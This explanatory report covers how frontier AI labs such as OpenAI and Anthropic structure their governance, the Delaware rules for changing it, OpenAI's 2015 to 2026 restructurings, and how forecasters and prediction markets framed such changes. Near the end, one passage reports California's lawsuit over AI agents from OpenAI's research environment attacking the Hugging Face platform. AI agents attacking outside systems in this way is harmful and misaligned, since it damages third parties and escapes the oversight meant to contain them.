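# Forecasting whether frontier AI labs will keep their original governance structures

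## What a lab's governance structure is and how it can change

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples outside China. A lab's governance structure is the set of rules that determine its legal form, who owns it, who appoints its board of directors and whose interests the board must serve. In most companies, shareholders own the business, elect the board and expect a profit. Several AI labs started out differently because their founders thought the technology might be dangerous or extremely profitable and did not want investors to have final control. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, founded by seven former OpenAI employees, gave a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company a part in choosing its directors.

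The governance rules that a lab's founders set do not always last. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, a reorganisation of who holds which shares and rights in a company. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Huamani (2026) put the company's value at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading and described new pressure from shareholders for profit. Forecasting in this field means assigning a probability to a named lab changing its ownership or form of control by a stated date.

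Investors want to know how likely a lab is to keep its governance structure because control affects the price of its stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* said some buyers might pay less for Anthropic's stock because the company has a duty to weigh the public good. Staff want to know because a promise about who controls the company may be part of why they joined. The public also has a stake, most clearly when a charity is involved. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* noted that OpenAI had pledged that all its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its founding purpose.

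### The main forms

A control right is a power to appoint or remove directors, or to approve or block a major decision. Control rights in a company usually come with a financial stake, but in the structures below they often do not. These structures differ mainly in who holds the control rights.

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the board of a business. At OpenAI, for example, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds only part of the for-profit company's shares, but it alone appoints the company's directors and it can remove them. Delaware's attorney general made that power a condition of the 2025 recapitalisation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

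A capped-profit company pays investors up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that goes elsewhere, in OpenAI's case to the nonprofit. The cap does not determine who picks the board. OpenAI's commercial arm took the capped-profit form in 2019 and gave it up in the recapitalisation, when it became OpenAI Group Public Benefit Corporation (Fortune, 2025).

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. PBC status does not change how directors are elected, so a lab that wants more protection than this balancing duty provides must add another safeguard.

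Anthropic added a trust with a special class of share, which has different powers from ordinary shares, such as a right to elect particular directors. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single such share, and that its five trustees vote it as a unit, cannot sell it, and earn nothing from it.

Founder voting shares protect a person's control of the company, rather than a purpose as a trust does. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, so he controls the company even though other people own most of it. Finally, a lab can be a subsidiary of a larger company, as xAI is of SpaceX. As the controlling shareholder, the parent can usually rewrite the lab's rules whenever it likes.

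Labs can combine these forms. OpenAI has both nonprofit control and PBC status, and Anthropic is a PBC with a trust and, since its listing, founder voting shares. Whether a lab's structure will change is therefore a separate question for each layer, since one layer can change while the others stay the same.

### The legal routes of change

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporate statute sets the default rules on whose approval a decision needs. A company's charter (formally its certificate of incorporation) can set stricter approval requirements.

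The simplest way to change the structure is to amend the company's charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board first adopts a resolution proposing the amendment and declaring it advisable. The shareholders then vote, and the amendment needs a majority of all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the amendment would harm the powers of one class of shares, the holders of that class also vote separately, even if their shares are normally non-voting. The company then files the amendment with Delaware's Secretary of State.

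Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, stresses that shareholders cannot start a charter amendment and that nobody can amend the charter against the board's will. Whoever controls the board can therefore veto any amendment. Because of the class vote, the owner of the only share in a special class can also block an amendment that would weaken that share, however few votes it otherwise carries. Founders can also write a higher voting threshold into the charter, say 80%, and later shareholders can remove that clause only by the same 80% vote.

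In a nonprofit without shares, a majority of the board can amend the charter on its own, unless the charter gives members a vote. Under internal rules alone, a charity's mission is therefore easier to rewrite than a company's share rights. The main constraint on changing the mission is outside supervision.

Conversion turns a corporation into another kind of legal entity, such as a limited liability company, or moves it to another state. The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* also requires a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting shares for this. (Becoming a PBC is also called "converting", but legally it is a charter amendment.) Charities mostly cannot use this route. The conversion section does not authorise a charitable corporation to convert if doing so would lose or impair its charitable status, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*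 subchapter bars such a nonprofit from merging with a PBC. The practical alternative is to reorganise the business underneath the charity, as OpenAI did.

In a merger, each company's board approves an agreement, and then holders of a majority of each company's outstanding voting shares must adopt it. But an acquirer can skip its own shareholders' vote if it survives the merger with its charter unchanged and issues new shares worth no more than 20% of its existing common stock. A buyer of a listed company can also avoid a shareholder meeting by first acquiring enough shares through a public offer.

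Mergers can also weaken the rights attached to special shares. A merger agreement can rewrite the surviving company's entire charter, and the merger section does not require the separate class vote that protects a special share against an ordinary amendment. Careful drafters add this protection explicitly. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists any change that singles out the nonprofit's special shares for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise", among the decisions that need the nonprofit's written approval.

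A company can also sell its business and remain as a shell. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires approval from the board and a majority of the outstanding voting shares to sell "all or substantially all" of the assets, but it doesn't define "substantially all." Judges consider whether the assets are vital to the company's operation and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's guide to the case law.

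Recapitalisation before a stock market listing is done through a large charter amendment. The board proposes new classes of shares, existing holders approve them and swap their old shares for new ones, and any class that loses powers votes separately. Investors who might resist at other times have a strong reason to agree, since the listing is how they get their money out. Anthropic's founders held no extra votes until the company prepared to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock in it, only one of which was for sale. The new public shareholders had no vote on this structure.

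In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger firm licenses a lab's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company, as Microsoft did with the startup Inflection in 2024. The lab's board signs a licence, and the employees resign and sign new contracts. Shareholders get a vote only if the licence amounts to disposing of substantially all the lab's assets, and lawyers can often structure it so that it does not. The charter and any trust or public purpose remain in place, but the people who built the models work elsewhere. Whether that counts as a change of governance structure depends on how the forecaster words the question.

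When a charity owns or controls the lab, changes to its structure may also have to satisfy state attorneys general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's review of OpenAI ran from 9 October 2024 to 28 October 2025, and the office hired its own lawyers and financial adviser. The review ended in a "statement of no objection", which is weaker than an approval because the attorney general only agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the change. Under the memorandum with California, the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors.

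OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the company dropped that part after the two attorneys general pressed it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) lists 20 concessions. It describes the result as much better than the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Judging by this one case, supervision by attorneys general can slow a change, make it public and alter its terms without stopping it.

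### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 and has since twice lowered the shareholder vote a company needs to become or stop being one. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* set the original thresholds. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) contains the version in force after the 2015 amendments.

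| Rules from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being a PBC |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class of shares, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares |
| 2020 | Majority of the outstanding voting shares | Majority of the outstanding voting shares |

The 2013 rule also counted every class of stock separately, so the holders of one small class could keep a company a PBC against everyone else's wishes. The 2015 amendments removed that veto, and the 2020 amendments removed the special vote altogether, leaving the ordinary rules for amendments and mergers. The 2020 change lowered the barrier to becoming a PBC, as legislators intended and as the law firm Wilson Sonsini told its clients. It lowered the barrier to giving up PBC status by the same amount, and another firm, Sullivan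 & Cromwell (2020), noted that the change applied in both directions.

The 2020 amendments also ended appraisal rights for these changes. An appraisal right lets a dissenting shareholder ask a court to value their shares and make the company pay that amount, which can make a change expensive even if enough shareholders approve it. In July 2020, the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no listed Delaware company that had switched to the PBC form. Veeva Systems, a software firm listed since 2013, did so in 2021. One case is weak evidence, but the timing is consistent with the earlier voting threshold having discouraged companies from switching.

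It is up to shareholders to enforce the public purpose. To sue over the directors' duty to balance interests, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's value after its first trading day, this lowers the threshold from $35 billion of stock to $2 million, or about one share in 875,000, which thousands of investors could meet.

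A suit against a PBC's directors is hard to win, because a director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such, so a member of the public who thinks a lab has abandoned its purpose has no claim under these rules. The PBC subchapter gives the attorney general no role either, though OpenAI's case differs because a charity sits above the company. The form does give legal protection to a board that wants to put its mission first. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, whom Ortutay interviewed, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a PBC could have weighed other factors, though little would have required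 them to.

### The forecasting terms

The law determines who can block a change to a lab's governance structure. Measuring how often changes happen anyway means counting them, which has its own terminology. All the figures in this part are invented.

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one, such as 40 nonprofit insurers. The base rate is how often the event happened in that group, ignoring anything particular to the current case. If 8 of the 40 insurers became ordinary companies within five years, the five-year base rate is 20%. In practice, most disagreement is over which reference class to use, because a different group would give a different base rate.

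AI labs are few and differ in age, so it helps to count how long each has been observed as well as how many there are. One lab observed for one year is a lab-year. The hazard rate is the number of changes per lab-year among labs that have not yet changed. For example, 3 changes in 30 lab-years give a hazard rate of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of change each year. The chance of a change within three years is then 27% rather than 30%, because a lab has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 chance of staying unchanged for all three.

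A signal is something an outsider can observe that is more common before a structural change than at other times, such as a report that a lab has hired banks for a stock market listing. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears when a change follows than when none does. If a signal appeared before 60% of changes and in 10% of comparable periods without a change, its ratio is 6.

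To combine a base rate with a signal, the forecaster uses odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence. A starting probability (a "prior") of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 6 gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%.

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the change happens and 0.36 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

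## OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2026 and what outsiders could see coming

OpenAI's leaders changed its structure twice in its first ten years. In 2019 they put a for-profit company under the nonprofit, and in October 2025 they restructured that company in the recapitalisation. In between, they announced a plan to end nonprofit control and then withdrew it. The abandoned plan is as useful to a forecaster as the completed changes, because it was OpenAI's stated intention for four months and still did not happen.

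### From charity to capped-profit company

On 8 December 2015, OpenAI's founders filed to incorporate it in Delaware as a corporation without stock, so nobody could own shares in it. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign that former OpenAI staff helped to lead, quotes the articles of incorporation as ruling out "the private gain of any person".

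OpenAI's founders were thinking of DeepMind, which had run short of money and sold itself to Google. According to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, a guest post by an outsider who had studied the company in depth, Elon Musk did not trust Google or any other corporate owner with AGI. But OpenAI soon ran short of money too, because donations, including $44 million from Musk, could not pay for the computing power that better models needed. Sam Altman wanted to bring in investors. Musk says he objected to the pursuit of profit, while Altman says Musk agreed to it but wanted to be in charge. Musk left, and in 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary.

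The subsidiary capped investors' returns at up to 100 times what they put in. Company law has no standard form for capped returns, so OpenAI sold "profit participation units", a hybrid of stock and bond. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

On paper, the nonprofit had strong control. It managed the subsidiary directly, the mission had to come before profit in every decision, and OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI so that the nonprofit would keep control of it.

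### The dismissal and return of Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. No charter or share right changed, but Altman replaced most of the idealists on the board with what a guest author on Astral Codex Ten calls standard Silicon Valley business types.

The episode showed investors that the nonprofit's directors could act against their wishes at any time. It also showed how little regard some executives had for the directors' legal position. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, recounts a reported exchange in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the director Helen Toner that her vote to fire Altman had violated her duties. Under OpenAI's structure at the time, her duty was to humanity, not to shareholders.

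### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was planning to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general opened a review within weeks, before OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

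The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special powers. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this would also have ended nearly all supervision of the business by the attorneys general.

A charity may not sell its assets for less than they are worth, so the board also needed a price it could defend. Altman had suggested about $40 billion, according to a guest post on Astral Codex Ten. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

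According to press reports, investors in OpenAI's two most recent funding rounds already had the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company did not end nonprofit control by certain deadlines. OpenAI did not say in May 2025 what would happen to these terms.

### Why the profit caps mattered to investors

The reported refund terms concerned control, but investors may have cared more about the caps on their profits. In May 2025 Altman wrote that capped profit had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did in a world with many AGI companies. Obsolete found this hard to believe, because a cap reduces an investor's return only if the company earns colossal profits. If no single company was going to earn that much, as Altman implied, investors had no reason to want the caps removed. They reportedly did, which suggests they saw a real chance of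 reaching them.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, drew a different conclusion from the same observation. He argued that a limit of 100 times the original investment hardly hampers fundraising, so the purpose of the restructuring must have been to escape the duty to humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) also emphasized control, saying that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit governance.

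The outcome favours the first explanation. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board, the caps were removed, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank still approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, as Obsolete reported in October 2025. This evidence is imperfect, because the same deal also gave investors a weaker form of nonprofit control.

How much the nonprofit gave up depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Obsolete used an extreme case from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. With the holdings OpenAI announced in October 2025, and ignoring later dilution, Microsoft's stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion and the nonprofit's about $8 trillion, plus some extra shares.

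The nonprofit did better from the exchange in ordinary outcomes. A 2023 press report put its direct equity at about 2%, which would have been worth $10 billion at the company's October 2025 value of $500 billion, but it received equity worth $130 billion. OpenAI never published the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the valuation at which the exchange becomes a loss for the nonprofit.

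### The reversal of May 2025

Opposition grew quickly after the December announcement. That month Meta, a competitor, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to step in. In late January a group of 25 charities urged him to take legal action. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the state to dissolve the nonprofit and give the proceeds of its assets to a new, independent charity.

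Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had used his donations to a charity to build a huge commercial company. In early 2025 he also offered the nonprofit $97.4 billion for the business. The board was never likely to accept, but the bid made it much harder for OpenAI to convince a regulator that $40 billion was a fair price.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. She indicated that Musk's case looked strong if he had standing to sue, which depended on whether he had attached conditions to his donations. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had written to the court that she could demand changes to the deal or seek an injunction herself.

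Former employees, legal scholars and Nobel laureates signed Not For Private Gain's open letter in April. It argued that no sale price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control over how AGI is developed, because that control was central to its purpose.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, it attributed the decision to deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and "engagement" with the two attorneys general. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because either of them could have tried to stop the transaction, while the charities, former staff and competitors could only supply them with arguments and political cover. Musk's suit could in principle have blocked it too, but his standing was in doubt.

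The May plan fell short of what the critics wanted. The nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors, but the same people would initially sit on both boards, and the plan would remove the profit caps. In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain objected that the directors of an ordinary PBC would have no duty to put the mission first unless the company's charter said so. The final terms partly met that objection.

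### The terms of 28 October 2025

After the recapitalisation, Not For Private Gain compared the old structure with the December plan and the outcome:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the board and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
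| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity and all profit above the caps | Reported $30 billion | 26% of equity and a warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes | No | Yes, through the nonprofit and the signed conditions |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of OpenAI Group PBC at closing, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary stock with uncapped returns. The Foundation also has a warrant entitling it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

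Microsoft could also have blocked the deal, and it negotiated its own terms. Fortune reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The attorneys general attached conditions, which appear in a memorandum with the California Attorney General and in a parallel statement from the Delaware Department of Justice. The main ones are:

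- The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the Foundation. On safety and security issues its directors must consider only that mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. It can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
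- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission clause, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, though the company's own board decides who counts as independent.
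- Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission every year.

Under the company's charter, either the Foundation or a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Some accounts of the deal wrongly say that only the Foundation can remove directors. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders held 74% of the votes at closing. They could therefore have reached two-thirds without the Foundation, but they would have needed nine-tenths of their own votes, which was impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacements.

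All the Foundation's powers over the board depend on a special share class, the Class N stock. The California memorandum grants these powers "so long as" the Foundation holds that stock, and lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give it up. The memorandum doesn't list giving up the stock among the events that require 21 days' notice, but it does list a change of control, and giving up the stock would almost certainly count as one. The attorneys general could also sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission. So the conditions make it slow and legally risky to abandon nonprofit control, but they do not forbid it.

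### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The American Bazaar gave the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022 respectively, and 14 November 2021 for a third claim. OpenAI argued that any harm Musk complained of had occurred before those dates, when the capped-profit company already existed and Microsoft was investing in it.

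Fortune (2026) stressed that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The trial therefore left that legal question unresolved, and a donor who sues another lab promptly could still raise it. Musk told his followers he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Free Press Journal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

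### The listing plans and the special share

Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, and OpenAI issued new shares for all of it, the round would have cut a 26% stake to about 22%. The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock, so a smaller stake does not reduce that right.

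On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a week after Anthropic had done the same, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. The regulator can review a confidential filing before investors can read it, so outsiders learned that OpenAI intended to list but not what share structure it would use.

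The expected listing date has since moved back. In June Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year" (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report*). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it would come in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of public alarm about AI safety. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether Altman found it easier to talk about distant dangers than about present business concerns. In early November Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

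The special share has become part of the argument about the listing. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) asked the SEC to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. They wrote on behalf of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. They complained, among other things, that the company's charter gives the Foundation authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them, and that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

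An owner with no money in the company could overrule everyone who has invested in it, which is a real risk for a buyer of the stock but may be an advantage for the mission. If the Foundation held no ordinary shares, it would have no share value to lose when its committee held back a profitable model, although its warrant would still give it a financial interest in the company.

Several states subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety within days of the June announcement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). Aguilar and Bracy said California had confirmed to them that it was still investigating the company. In November, California sued over a July incident in which AI agents from OpenAI's research environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement,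 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. It relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it does not directly challenge OpenAI's structure.

The OpenAI Foundation reportedly held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights on 31 December 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. These figures predate the March funding round, so the holding is probably worth more today. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites a New York Times report that ranked it as the largest American charity. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held.

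### How much notice outsiders had

Some of these changes came with months of public warning, while others came with none:

| Change | Date | Early public sign | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board fires Altman | November 2023 | None known | None |
| Plan to end nonprofit control | 27 December 2024 | Reuters report, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Decision to keep nonprofit control | 5 May 2025 | Financial Times report on special voting rights, 17 February 2025 | 11 weeks |
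| End of the profit caps | 28 October 2025 | Altman's letter, 5 May 2025 | Nearly 6 months |
| Harder to fire the chief executive | October 2025 | Trial evidence, May 2026 | None |
| Confidential listing papers | 8 June 2026 | Critics' references to a listing, autumn 2025 | 7 months |

By January 2025 an outsider had good reason to expect OpenAI's structure to change within the year. OpenAI had published a plan, investors had set deadlines, and two attorneys general were examining the proposal. Someone who relied on the plan would have correctly predicted that OpenAI would change its legal form, but not who would appoint the board afterwards. The investors' deadlines were a better guide to whether and when OpenAI would act, and the attorneys general's reviews were a better guide to what it would have to keep.

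In hindsight, the most interesting sign was the Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against Musk's bid. The Foundation ended up with a right of that kind, but few readers in February 2025 could have known that a takeover defence would become the compromise with the attorneys general.

Changes to internal rules left no public trace. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a report in a trade newsletter, described testimony from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness. New bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, whereas previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Other documents are still secret. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not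 disclosed the terms of the warrant, and that the Safety and Security Committee's powers rest on an unpublished board resolution from September 2024.

### Whether nonprofit control survived

OpenAI and both attorneys general say that it did. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose. This is correct compared with the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost its say over the board. The nonprofit kept that say and gained a written rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The attorneys general gained specific promises that they can enforce in court. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said the outcome was better than he had expected, partly because the Foundation's directors still owe a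 legal duty to the mission.

Critics who compare the outcome with the 2019 structure say the nonprofit's control is only nominal. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the boards supports his view. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain warned that if those directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors would mean almost nothing and would mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

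OpenAI has since met the condition on separate directors. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the Foundation's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by critics of the company, called this the bare minimum because it raised the number of Foundation directors without a company board seat to only two of eleven. The count is correct, but Not For Private Gain had asked the year before for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description reasonably well.

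Not For Private Gain (2026) called the Hugging Face attack the most significant test yet of OpenAI's structure. California alleges that OpenAI ran dangerous models in a flawed testing environment without proper oversight. If the state proves this, it will be evidence that the Foundation's safety powers were not working, regardless of the charter's wording.

Weissman overstated one part of his case, since the nonprofit's board did once impose its will on the business by firing Altman. But the outcome is stronger evidence against the official view than Weissman's own argument, because the directors had to take Altman back within days, even though they had stronger legal powers in 2023 than the Foundation has now. The new bylaw makes a repeat harder, but the Foundation could do it by first replacing the company's directors and letting the new ones vote. The Foundation still has formal control,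 in that it appoints the company's board. Whether it keeps that control depends mostly on its own eleven directors, who can choose to give up the Class N stock, and nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

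## Wording the question, and how earlier forecasts fared

People disagree about whether OpenAI's nonprofit kept control partly because they mean different things by "control". A forecasting question has to define the word in advance, as two markets on the 2025 recapitalisation show. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, yes shares in a contract on OpenAI becoming a for-profit in 2025 ended up trading at 99.9 cents on the dollar, according to trade records on the data site Struct. Traders in Manifold's *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?*, a play-money market on the same year, put the chance at 7% in December. Both groups had the same facts, but Polymarket's rules counted a change of legal form, while Manifold's also required the nonprofit to lose control.

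### Five things that can change separately

A lab can change its legal form, who appoints its board, who gets its profits, who owns it, or its stated mission, and any of these can change while the others stay the same. OpenAI's recapitalisation changed three of the five:

| | Before October 2025 | After | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Capped-profit company | Public benefit corporation | Yes |
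| Who appoints the board | The nonprofit's board ran the business itself | The nonprofit appoints a separate board | No |
| Who gets the profits | Investors up to a cap, then the nonprofit | All shareholders, with no cap | Yes |
| Who owns the company | The nonprofit held about 2% of the equity | The nonprofit holds 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, others 47% | Yes |
| Stated mission | AGI that benefits all of humanity | The same | No |

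Both entries marked "no" are debatable. The question about the board resolves no because the same nonprofit still chooses who runs the business. But the nonprofit used to run the business directly, and Not For Private Gain called the new arrangement "a significant downgrade" from that. A question about whether the nonprofit's control had weakened would therefore resolve yes.

Whether OpenAI has kept its original mission depends on which document counts. The company's charter contains the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI describes the two organisations as sharing it. But Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed a change in the nonprofit's tax return. Earlier returns had described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, mentions neither safety nor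 financial return. Its new wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, had been in OpenAI's published charter of principles since 2018.

Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use the mission statement on a charity's tax return to judge whether the charity still deserves its exemption. But the statement is a poor basis for a forecasting question because OpenAI rewords it so often. Fortune (2026) counted six changes in nine years. A yearly question on whether the wording in the tax return had changed would have resolved yes more often than not, while the same question about the legal charter would probably have resolved no in 2025.

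### A market that turned on one phrase

The Manifold market was based on a Reuters report from September 2024. It would resolve yes if OpenAI's core business was a for-profit corporation and was "no longer controlled by a non-profit board". An earlier Manifold market with the same wording and a deadline at the end of 2024 had resolved no without dispute, because by then OpenAI had only published a plan.

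When OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, traders had to decide whether the nonprofit still had control in the question's sense. One pointed out that CNBC had described the nonprofit's 26% holding as "a controlling stake" and asked whether that counted. The question's author replied that the nonprofit's board had governed the business directly under the old structure. If the nonprofit now had only indirect control through its shares, without ultimate authority under the company's rules, the author would consider its control to have ended, which would favour a yes resolution.

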